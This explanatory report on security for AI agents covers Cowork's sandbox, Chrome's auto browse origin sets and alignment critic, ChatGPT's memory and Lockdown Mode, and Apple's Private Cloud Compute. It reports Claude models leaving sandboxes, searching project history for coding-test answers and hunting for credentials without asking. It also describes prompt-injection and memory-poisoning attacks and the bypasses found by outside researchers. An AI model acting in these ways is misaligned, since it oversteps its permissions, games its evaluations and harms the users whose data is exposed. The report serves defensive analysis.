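Isolation can also hinder a company's security team. Security software on an employee's computer normally monitors other programs, but it cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

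An injection can also leave instructions in files the agent is allowed to change, such as those in a shared folder or its own notes, and the agent may load those instructions again the next time it starts. Neither kind of sandbox prevents this, because writing to these files is part of the agent's job. Anthropic expects checks at the start of each session to become more common.

Willison (2026) welcomed the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. However, Anthropic chose which incidents to publish, and readers cannot tell from them how often its products fail.

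### Models that exceed their access without an attacker

A model can also go beyond its permissions while trying to finish a legitimate task. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete their work, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

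In one incident that informed the design of auto mode, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Anthropic explains that auto mode blocks such searches because the credentials might be meant for a different task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in that model, which Anthropic released in November mainly for approved organizations.

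## Chrome's browsing agent: limits on which sites it may read and change

A sandbox like Claude Code's controls which files and servers a program can reach. This helps less in a web browser, where an agent has to visit websites to do anything and the user may be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and several shops at once. In December 2025, Google published a design for a Chrome agent that restricts it to websites relevant to its task. The agent, called auto browse and built on Google's Gemini models, launched the following month.

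### How browsers keep websites apart

When a user logs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. The user might then open a malicious page in another tab. Without separation between sites, a script (program code) on that page could request the bank's pages with the user's cookie and read the account balance.

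The same-origin policy prevents this by letting a script read only pages from its own origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of the scheme (such as "https"), host name and port number in a page's address. If any of these differs, the browser refuses access. The policy also covers frames, which let one page display another, such as an advertisement inside a news article. Chrome adds site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes, so a flaw in the code that displays one page is less likely to expose another site's data.

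These rules restrict scripts, but users can still copy an address from one tab and paste it into another. Like a user, an agent can read a page and later type its text into a page from a different origin, because the text stays in the agent's context. No script breaks the policy in the process.

A malicious page can exploit this by planting an instruction to copy data from another site into a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues had an open-source browser agent summarize a page that contained a frame with private data from another site, then write the summary into a text box on the same page. The agent copied the private data into the box every time.

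### Two sets of origins

Google's answer is to limit what the agent can reach during each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes "agent origin sets", which divide the permitted origins into two groups:

- *Read-only origins.* The agent receives content from these pages but cannot click or type on them.
- *Read-writable origins.* The agent can read these pages and also click and type.

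Under the full design, Chrome does not send the model any content from other origins, including content in frames. A user would still see the advertisement on a shop's page, but the agent would not, so instructions planted in the advertisement would not reach it. The agent can pass on what it has read only to the writable origins.

The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses each action, can propose a new origin but cannot add it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. That function never receives untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot give it instructions directly. The same kind of check applies when a page would send the agent to a new origin. A web address can carry private data, as in EchoLeak, so ordinary code also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

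The public code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, contains a more detailed procedure. As of mid-2026, Chrome's checks before the agent opened a page ran in this order:

1. If the user's employer has explicitly allowed or blocked the page, that decision is final.
2. Otherwise, Chrome consults its own lists of allowed and blocked sites.
3. If neither list applies and the new page has the same origin as the current one, the agent may proceed.
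4. If the origin is different, Chrome checks whether it is sensitive. If so, Chrome asks the user, unless the user has already approved that origin.
5. If the origin is not sensitive and Chrome has already allowed it, the agent may proceed.
6. If the origin is new, Chrome asks a server whether to permit it.

If the server does not give a valid answer, Chrome refuses, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. However, Chromium's code includes a setting that records the server's refusals without enforcing them. The code does not show which settings Google has turned on for ordinary users.

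Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Google determines which origins are relevant and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The gating function is shielded from web pages, but the planner that proposes the origins is not, so a hijacked planner could propose an attacker's site that looks plausible for the task.

### A shopping task under these rules

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the ingredients in an online recipe and put them in a basket at the user's regular grocer. The user is logged in to the grocer's site and to webmail. Under the full design, the origins would probably be divided like this:

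| Origin | Set | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Read-only | Read the recipe and the comments below it |
| Advertiser, in a frame on the recipe page | Neither | Nothing |
| Grocer | Read-writable | Search for products and fill the basket |
| Webmail | Neither | Nothing |

Suppose a stranger's comment below the recipe contains an instruction to publish the user's latest emails as a reply. To follow it, the planner must first propose opening the webmail, and the gating function should block that because the grocery task does not require email. Even if the gating function wrongly allows it, the agent cannot post the reply because the recipe site is read-only.

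Google's first version lacked the second obstacle. Parker writes that it used a simpler form of gating that tracks only the read-writable set. That version cannot mark the recipe site as read-only, so an agent that could open the site could presumably also type in its comment box. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more.

Neither version controls what the agent does within a permitted site. The stranger could use the comment to ask for an expensive brand of olive oil, and the agent could add it to the basket because the grocer's site is writable.

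An origin can also contain both private data and text from strangers. A user's private GitHub repositories and a stranger's bug report normally share an origin, so the attack on GitHub's connector could happen entirely within one permitted site. Webmail has the same problem, since anyone can send the user a message. Chrome's third check lets the agent move within an origin without a new decision about relevance.

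A task may also legitimately need both a private site and a public one. If a user asks the agent to check a work calendar and then answer a question on a forum, the calendar is readable and the forum is writable, so the sets permit the agent to post the calendar's contents on the forum. Wang and colleagues propose a finer rule called SOPGuard, which uses labels like those in FIDES to record the origin of each piece of data. Before the agent writes data to a page with a different origin, the software asks the user.

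In their tests, SOPGuard eliminated the leaks and increased running time by between 2.07% and 5.79%. But it requires approval to transfer ingredients from a recipe to a grocer, just as it does to transfer a calendar to a forum. Google's sets allow the first transfer without interrupting the user, but they would not stop the second.

### The user alignment critic

A second safeguard, the user alignment critic, checks individual actions after the planner chooses them and before Chrome carries them out. The critic is a separate model, also built with Gemini, that compares each action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. If its proposals keep failing, the planner can return control to the user.

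The critic receives only metadata describing the agent's proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. Parker names the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome isolates the critic instead of the planner. The planner reads web pages directly, so an injection can hijack it, and the critic has to catch the resulting action.

Because the critic is shielded from page content, text on a page cannot directly influence it. A comment that falsely claims to come from the user or describes a made-up emergency might lead the planner to propose opening the webmail during the grocery task. The critic would receive only that proposal and could detect that it doesn't fit the request.

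The same shielding prevents the critic from judging anything that depends on the page. It cannot tell whether a product's description is false or whether a review steered the agent toward a particular brand, so adding the expensive olive oil to the basket looks like part of the task. A hijacked planner also chooses which actions to propose and may be able to influence how they appear to the critic. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". Claude Code's auto mode has a similar gap.

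Vague requests make the critic's task harder because more actions fit them. If the user asks the agent to finish whatever setup steps a page lists, an attacker who can edit the page can choose the steps. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports tests of browser agents without such a critic. Planted text led to unauthorized access grants or settings changes in all 73 attack runs. In the 70 runs where the receiving service checked the request against details fixed before the task, the service rejected it every time.

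In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026), a product director at Google, writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. This claim is too strong because the critic relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Google has not published how often the critic misses a harmful action or blocks a legitimate one, so outsiders cannot compare it with the classifier in Claude Code.

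### Confirmations, passwords and detection

Some actions need the user's approval even if the critic approves them. Before the agent opens a site, Chrome checks it against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and asks the user first if it is listed. This check is deterministic, but it protects only the sites on the list.

A mixture of fixed rules and models determines when the agent stops before purchases, payments and messages. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It also aims to get confirmation before it starts a task, sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. Google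 warns that the agent could still complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible for the agent's actions.

In the grocery task, the agent should therefore fill the basket and leave payment to the user, who then has a chance to notice the olive oil. Approval fatigue can weaken this protection if the user has already approved several forms.

The model has no direct access to stored passwords. With the user's permission, Google Password Manager signs in to a site on the agent's behalf, and the user can later withdraw permission for that site. A hijacked agent therefore cannot send the stored password to an attacker, but it can use the account once the sign-in is complete or if the user was already logged in.

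Chrome also runs a classifier on every page the agent sees to detect text meant to turn the agent against the user's goal. The classifier runs while the planner reads the page and blocks actions based on content it flags. Parker acknowledges that it cannot catch everything. Google also trains the planner on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which Microsoft uses in Copilot too. Both measures are meant to make the planner harder to mislead.

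To find remaining weaknesses, Google automatically generates malicious test sites and measures how often they derail the agent. The tests focus on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and on attacks that could do lasting harm, such as through payments or stolen credentials. Google uses the attacks' success rates, which it has not published, to check its changes.

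Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) lists three kinds of failure that qualify: a harmful action taken without confirmation, a leak of sensitive data that the user had no real chance to refuse, and a bypass of a safeguard that should have stopped the attack. The second kind would cover attacks like EchoLeak.

### Release and outside tests

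Auto browse launched on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026), at first only for Google's more expensive AI subscriptions. In August it reached US subscribers on Android (Dsilva, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, 2026). On 4 December, McNeal reported its extension to cheaper subscriptions in the United States and India (*Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, 2026).

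Google still describes the feature as experimental. In its August account, Google describes the critic and the limit to relevant origins as parts of the product, but does not make clear whether Chrome now keeps separate sets of read-only and read-writable origins. Companies can apply their data loss prevention rules to the agent, and the browser's history marks pages the agent visited.

The best outside evidence on Chrome comes from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. Four of the agents could both read frames from other origins and act on pages:

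| Agent | Read text in masked password fields | Acted on a page's instructions when the user asked it to |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | No | No |

The researchers completed a data theft between two test sites only with Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome met the other preconditions for such an attack, but the simple injection they tried did not work on it. They warn that a more sophisticated one might. The test came within weeks of auto browse's launch, so it is weak evidence about later versions.

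Wang and colleagues attempted more attacks but did not test Chrome. They had agents handle private data on one artificial website and then visit another that contained planted instructions. Atlas copied the targeted data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Without the planted instructions, the researchers saw no leaks between the separately visited pages. They wrote the attacks on Atlas by hand, and automated searches for better wording produced higher success rates on the open-source agents.

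### Confirmed failures in browser agents

The best-known case involved Comet, the browser from the AI company Perplexity. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how security researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a web page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet opened other sites and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Limiting an agent to relevant origins directly addresses this kind of attack, since summarizing a page does not require access to the user's email.

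In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits described further data leaks in agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It did not name the products because their makers had declined to coordinate the disclosure. Like Google, the firm recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that an attack called BragJack could let malicious browser extensions manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Extensions are add-on programs that users install in the browser, often with permission to read or change web pages. Origin sets are designed to contain hostile websites, and they offer less protection against extensions the user has already installed.

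### Browsing while logged out

A simpler way to protect accounts is to withhold the cookies that log the agent in. Atlas offers this option. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, its agent mode could access personalized pages only after they switched it to a logged-in state. Without that access, the agent sees what any visitor would see. An injection may still mislead the agent completely, but the attacker has no open session with the user's mailbox or bank to exploit.

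Auto browse can access every site where the user is signed in, subject to the limits for each task. Google's nearest equivalent to logged-out browsing is the remote browser in Gemini Spark, a separate agent that can also use the user's own Chrome. The remote browser starts without the local browser's sessions, and when a site requires a login, the task pauses until the user takes over. If the user signs in there, the agent presumably gains access to that account, but not to the others open on the user's computer.

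For the grocery task, a logged-out agent could read the recipe and compare prices, and might be able to fill a guest basket. It could not use the saved delivery address or repeat an earlier order. The stranger's comment could still lead the agent to add the wrong olive oil, but the agent could not get into the webmail, whatever the planner, the gating function and the critic decided. Because this protection does not depend on a model, it is stronger than a relevance check for any task that does not need an account.

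It does not cover private information that reaches the agent another way. A user may include an address or a medical condition in the request, and Spark can also draw on connected apps and earlier chats. A misled agent could enter those details in a form on a public site. The setting in Atlas also persists, so if a user turns on logged-in access for one task, it stays on for the next unless they switch it off.

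## ChatGPT: what users can decide about memory, connected data and outgoing traffic

Besides the login setting in Atlas, OpenAI lets users decide which earlier conversations ChatGPT may draw on, which apps it can read and, since 2026, how freely it may contact outside servers. These settings can keep private data out of an attacker's reach, but they overlap in ways that are easy to misunderstand.

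### How earlier conversations enter the context

ChatGPT's memory system stores information about users and adds relevant parts to the context of later chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it developed. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, were notes that ChatGPT made during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful details from past chats without a user's request. In June 2026 a more capable version became the basis of the whole memory system.

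Dreaming also rewrites what it has stored. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which Dreaming later replaces with a note that the user went there. The model therefore receives the software's current account of the user, which may differ from anything the user wrote.

Besides past chats, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists several sources that ChatGPT can draw on, depending on the plan and region: saved memories, files in the user's library, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes. ChatGPT searches these sources when doing so is likely to improve an answer. It may also use a remembered location or diet to word a web search, so a personal detail can leave the conversation even without an attack.

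OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. None of these criteria covers who wrote the information, which matters when Gmail is a source because anyone can send the user an email.

### What each control changes

The main controls affect different things, and several leave the original information in place:

| Control | Effect on what the model receives | What remains |
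|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized temporary chat | No memories, custom instructions or plugins | A copy that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days |
| Personalized temporary chat | Existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, but the chat creates no new memories | The same copy |
| Project-only memory | Other chats in the same project, and none from outside it | The project's chats |
| "Don't mention this again" | Fewer references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
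| Deleting a saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses that memory | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turning off memory | No personalization from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnecting an app | No further access to the app | Earlier chats that used its content |

A user who wants to remove a single fact from ChatGPT, such as a medical diagnosis, may have to delete it in several places. Deleting the conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the conversation. The user has to delete both, then check the memory summary, other chats, library files and connected apps for further mentions. The change can then take time to reach every part of the system.

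Temporary chats had no access to memories until 27 August 2026. On that date, Notebookcheck reports, OpenAI added a choice between personalized and non-personalized temporary chats and kept non-personalized as the default. Users have to choose before sending the first message and cannot change the setting afterward. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which can then contribute to memory even if it began without personalization.

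Project-only memory is the closest of these controls to the context separation in the research designs. A consultant could keep each client in a separate project, and ChatGPT would not carry one client's plans into another's chats. When the feature arrived in August 2025, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT release notes* that it was what he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory. He had previously asked for finer control over which old conversations the model considers. Project-only memory also follows the idea behind contextual integrity, that information suited to one setting may be inappropriate in another.

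However, a project does not separate the sources inside it from one another. If the consultant uploads a stranger's document to a client's project, the document's text can still enter the same context as that client's private files. Users can also share a project with collaborators, who then work from the same files, instructions and conversations and can each add text that the model will read.

### Connected apps

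Connecting an app gives ChatGPT access to material that the user did not write and may not have read. The connected service's permissions still apply, so ChatGPT cannot open a file that the user could not open. As with Copilot, these permissions do not separate a stranger's message from the user's private mail.

A stranger's message can now also start a ChatGPT task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced in August 2026 that Plus and Pro subscribers could set up tasks that run when an email reaches Gmail, someone posts in a Slack channel or there is activity on a GitHub pull request. ChatGPT might then draft next steps from a client's feedback while the user is away. Actions that require approval wait for the user, but the model reads the message before the user is asked to approve anything. EchoLeak, by contrast, required the user to ask Copilot a question first.

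The same release let ChatGPT's browser work on some sites that require a login. The user enters the password on the site's own screen and the model never receives it, though the session may stay open for later tasks. As in Chrome, this protects the password but doesn't limit what a misled agent can do in the account.

### Storage and training

Keeping information from the model is different from keeping it from OpenAI, and the settings are in separate menus. Memory is under "Personalization", and the use of chats for training is under "Data controls". ChatGPT can still base answers on last year's conversations after a user turns off training, and OpenAI may still use those conversations to train future models if the user turns off only memory.

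OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. It does not train on temporary chats either, unless the user saves them. If a temporary chat uses a customized version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for more than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

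OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations to help ChatGPT respond more safely, even when the user has turned memory off. None of these settings prevents OpenAI's servers from processing the text, a problem that Apple's Private Cloud Compute addresses.

### When a stranger's text becomes a memory

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory. An ordinary prompt injection loses its effect when the user starts a new chat, but a planted memory can affect any later chat that draws on it.

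In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could get ChatGPT to save a memory chosen by an attacker. He reported this to OpenAI in May, and the company classed it as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. In September he published a more serious demonstration using ChatGPT's Mac app. After the user asked about a hostile web page, ChatGPT stored an instruction from the page in its memory. In later conversations, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server.

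Two boundaries had failed. ChatGPT's memory tool saved an entry from outside text without asking the user. The Mac app then loaded images from outside addresses, which let data out in the same way as in EchoLeak. OpenAI had already restricted this image loading in the web version and did the same in the Mac app. That stopped the data theft, but at the time of Rehberger's report outside text could still write to memory.

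Rehberger found a similar weakness in Google's Gemini in February 2025. A document he asked Gemini to summarize caused it to save false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. Google rated the risk low. Gemini tells the user when it saves a memory, so an attentive user can delete a false one.

The underlying fault is that memory stores a note without recording where it came from. Once a web page's instruction is in memory, it looks like something the user wanted the assistant to know. Labels like those in FIDES could prevent this if they stayed with the note, as FLOWSH's labels stay with saved files. Dreaming would make labelling harder, because it combines many conversations into one account of the user. Under FIDES's join rule, a single untrusted source would make that whole account untrusted.

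Project-only memory should limit some of the damage from planted memories, since nothing from the project carries over into chats outside it. An unpersonalized temporary chat leaves out all memories, planted or genuine.

### Do users understand what the assistant remembers?

Users can correct a memory only if they know it exists. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that participants' ideas of how assistants remember varied greatly and often rested on inaccurate analogies. A substantial group believed memory lasts only for one conversation. Others thought it was part of the model's training data or an active way of processing information, and many admitted they did not understand it.

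Some participants believed that memory was short-lived, so they started a new chat to "reset" a model that was stuck on a flawed instruction. With memory on, a new chat may not be a fresh start, and a planted instruction could carry over without the user suspecting it.

Programmers sometimes make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier sessions that the model could not access. One asked the model to repeat a system message from an earlier conversation, and it replied that it retained nothing between interactions. Another insisted that they had already supplied a script. Some assistants can access earlier sessions with some settings, so experience with one product can mislead people about another.

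These studies show which misconceptions exist, but they are weak evidence of how common each one is. They also predate the June 2026 memory system, which needs fewer cues from the user, so users get fewer hints that it is storing something.

Memories can also contain more than the user meant to record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) compares ChatGPT's stored memories with what users had said, allowing for paraphrase. It first uses the latest message alone, then adds more of the conversation and earlier memories. One example is a memory that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. Such a memory might be a fair summary of several conversations and still be something the user would never have asked ChatGPT to save.

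People may also want help with a problem without having the assistant remember it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports interviews with people who had previously wanted an AI to forget something. In one of the study's scenarios, a user asks for advice about a partner who keeps cancelling plans. Participants rated how much mental effort it took to manage the memory and whether its contents were always clear to them. These measures are useful because a control that needs constant attention may fail the same way repeated permission prompts do.

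ChatGPT's own tools give users an incomplete view of what it uses to answer. The memory summary is high-level and can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use. A "Sources" list under an answer can link to the chat, file or email that contributed to it, but the list may not include everything that did. Where the option is available, users can return to the older saved memories, which they can read and delete one by one. These are easier to check, although OpenAI found that they went out of date.

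### Lockdown Mode

The memory settings reduce what an attacker could steal, while Lockdown Mode limits how the data could get out. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organizations using ChatGPT's enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. On 4 June it began to extend the mode to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The mode is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

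| Feature | Restriction | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Searches, though results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research and agent mode | Unavailable | Ordinary chat |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code cannot use the network, even with the user's approval | Editing text and code |
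| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files to analyze | Analysis of files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Uses that do not conflict with them |

With cached browsing, one of Lockdown Mode's restrictions, ChatGPT reads a copy of a web page that OpenAI has already stored. If ChatGPT contacted the website instead, the site's server would receive any data in the address. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that cached browsing sends no live requests outside the network OpenAI controls.

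Suppose a user uploads a supplier's proposal and asks ChatGPT to compare it with a confidential budget. The proposal contains a hidden instruction to open a web address that contains the budget figures. Even if ChatGPT doesn't recognize the injection and tries to open the address, the request goes to OpenAI's store of cached pages, and the attacker's server receives nothing.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because it uses deterministic rules to remove outward communication from the lethal trifecta. He considers this by far the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. The user in the example could not give up either of the other two, because the comparison needs both the budget and the proposal.

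The Canvas restriction is stricter than the permission prompts in Claude Code. A user in Lockdown Mode cannot approve network access for the code, so neither approval fatigue nor a persuasive message can lead them to allow it.

### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

OpenAI does not promise that the mode stops every leak, and neither its announcement nor its help page includes test results. Injected text can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a cached page and distort the answer. In the example, the budget would stay private, but the hidden instruction could still make ChatGPT recommend the supplier's offer, and the user might make a bad purchase.

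Lockdown Mode also does not change how memory works. If outside text planted a memory during a protected chat, that memory could affect a later chat with live web access. Users with personal accounts can easily create this situation by turning the mode off for a single chat. Someone who does so to look up a train time might forget that the chat can also draw on private conversations. Using an unpersonalized temporary chat for the lookup would keep those conversations out of the context.

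Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its existing network access. A developer who handles customers' data in both ChatGPT and Codex therefore has to set Codex's limits separately.

Apps are the largest remaining opening for organizations. In managed workspaces the mode does not turn off every app, because some essential work depends on them, and administrators choose which apps and actions remain. OpenAI ranks the choices by how easily an attacker could use them to receive data:

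- *High risk.* This group includes any action by an app the organization does not trust, even reading. It also includes changes made through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- *Medium risk.* Reading through a trusted app belongs here, as do searches of an index that administrators manage. Changes through a trusted app also belong here if only trusted people can see them, although OpenAI considers these riskier than reading.

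The ranking depends mainly on who can see the effect of an action. Opening a pull request on a public GitHub repository would be high risk because anyone can read it, while a comment in a private repository would be medium risk if all its members are trustworthy. Reading also carries risk, since it can bring in the secrets that an attacker wants to send elsewhere. OpenAI has no low-risk category for apps in this mode.

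### Routes that OpenAI missed

In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces it to the feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. The preview ran in a sandbox, but a gap in its handling of pop-up windows let content escape the restrictions. An attacker could have shown users a convincing fake update or stolen their chat messages, which in the desktop app required no click from the user. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September, on its own servers according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

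A week earlier, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. A person who opened a shared ChatGPT conversation and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account. Neither flaw depended on how well the model resisted injections.

In March, Check Point found a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could use this path to leak messages and uploaded files. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the user received no warning because the model operated as if the environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the leak as a transfer that needed approval. OpenAI has since closed the path. In September, Check Point Research described another covert channel,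 which connected different users' accounts.

These were failures of complete mediation, like the gaps in Copilot's link filter and list of approved hosts. Any new ChatGPT feature could open another route. Lockdown Mode still leaves attackers far fewer routes to try, because it removes whole features instead of inspecting how the model uses them.

### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. They mark a few existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that use the network and carry risks the industry has not fully solved. When developers give Codex internet access, for example, the settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. They can restrict Codex to particular domains and types of request on the same screen.

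The label helps a developer decide whether to turn on a feature, but it gives no protection once the feature is on and the agent has read a hostile page. OpenAI plans to remove a label when it judges that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It has not published a threshold for that decision, so users cannot tell from a missing label how often attacks on the feature still succeed.

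### User choice and safe defaults

OpenAI's case for making Lockdown Mode optional is that users lose useful features. The mode removes live browsing, agent mode and deep research, which many people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that the loss of function is worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. A strict default might also lead users to turn the mode off the first time it got in their way.

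The argument for safer defaults begins with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should depend on permission. Willison points out that the existence of the mode implies that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. People who have never heard of prompt injection use those ordinary settings. An attacker can also put one prompt injection on a web page that thousands of people ask about, so people who aren't prominent can lose private data too.

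Letting users choose works better for memory than for outgoing traffic. Only the user knows whether a diagnosis should come up in a conversation about work, so no default could be right for everyone. But hardly any user could have known that a page preview or a code environment could reach the internet. Administrators can make decisions about outgoing traffic for an organization's staff, while people with personal accounts have to make them themselves.

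A less disruptive default would apply the restrictions only when a chat contains both private data and outside text. A user could still browse live when asking about the weather, but would lose live browsing while comparing a supplier's proposal with a confidential budget. To do this, ChatGPT would need reliable records of where each piece of text came from, including the text in its memories.

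## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: keeping a user's data from the company that runs the model

Most cloud AI services, including ChatGPT, have to process a user's text in readable form, whatever settings the user chooses. Staff with enough access to the servers can often read the text too. Least privilege therefore has to cover the company that runs the model. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, tries to limit Apple's own access to user data when a request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone.

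### Why encryption is not enough

Messaging services such as iMessage use end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company running the service cannot read the messages. A cloud model cannot work this way because it needs readable text to produce an answer. Homomorphic encryption allows some computation on encrypted data, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains that it does not yet scale to large language models.

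Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a company's promise not to keep or look at users' text can fail even if nobody means to break it. A software update might add logging that accidentally records users' requests, or an administrator might copy them while backing up a server during an outage. Criminals who steal the administrator's login gain the same access. Outsiders generally cannot check the promise because they cannot tell what software the servers are running.

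### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC, each with its own mechanisms:

- *Stateless computation.* A server, which Apple calls a node, may use the data only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterward. It deletes the data after responding and periodically recycles the memory it used, in case something remains. A security processor, the Secure Enclave, also creates a new random key for the node's disk at every restart and does not save the old one, so any leftover files become unreadable.
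- *Enforceable guarantees.* Privacy must depend on technical limits that people can analyse. Each node runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add or change code while it is running. Load balancers and other supporting equipment do not have the keys to decrypt requests.
- *No privileged runtime access.* Apple's staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. The nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general logging system, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave.
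- *Non-targetability.* An attacker must not be able to pursue one user's data without attacking the whole system. An outside company's relay hides the user's internet address, anonymous tokens take the place of an account name, and only a few nodes can decrypt each request. To make tampering harder, Apple also takes high-resolution images of the server components before sealing them.
- *Verifiable transparency.* Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the same software handles real requests. Apple lists every release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected, and publishes the software itself.

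The third requirement is least privilege applied to administrators. This is somewhat inconvenient for Apple, because its engineers cannot log in to a faulty node to find out what went wrong.

### From the phone to deletion

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarize a long email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that such summaries use PCC, while proofreading happens on the device. Their account and Apple's together give this sequence:

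1. The phone shows an Apple identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. Apple signs the token without seeing its contents, a technique called a blind signature, so it cannot later connect the token to the user.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. The exchange goes through the relay, which knows the phone's internet address but cannot read the message.
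3. When the user asks for the summary, a load balancer proposes a small set of nodes. It has no information about who is asking.
4. The phone checks what software each of these nodes is running.
5. The phone encrypts the request and the email for the nodes that pass, then sends them through the relay with a one-time token. A gateway checks the token but cannot decrypt the request.
6. A node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the summary.
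7. The node deletes the request, the email and the summary.

The check in step 4 is called remote attestation. The node's hardware signs a measurement of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule for accepting software *B* as

A(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(m(*B*)) ∧ m(*B*) ∈ *L*,

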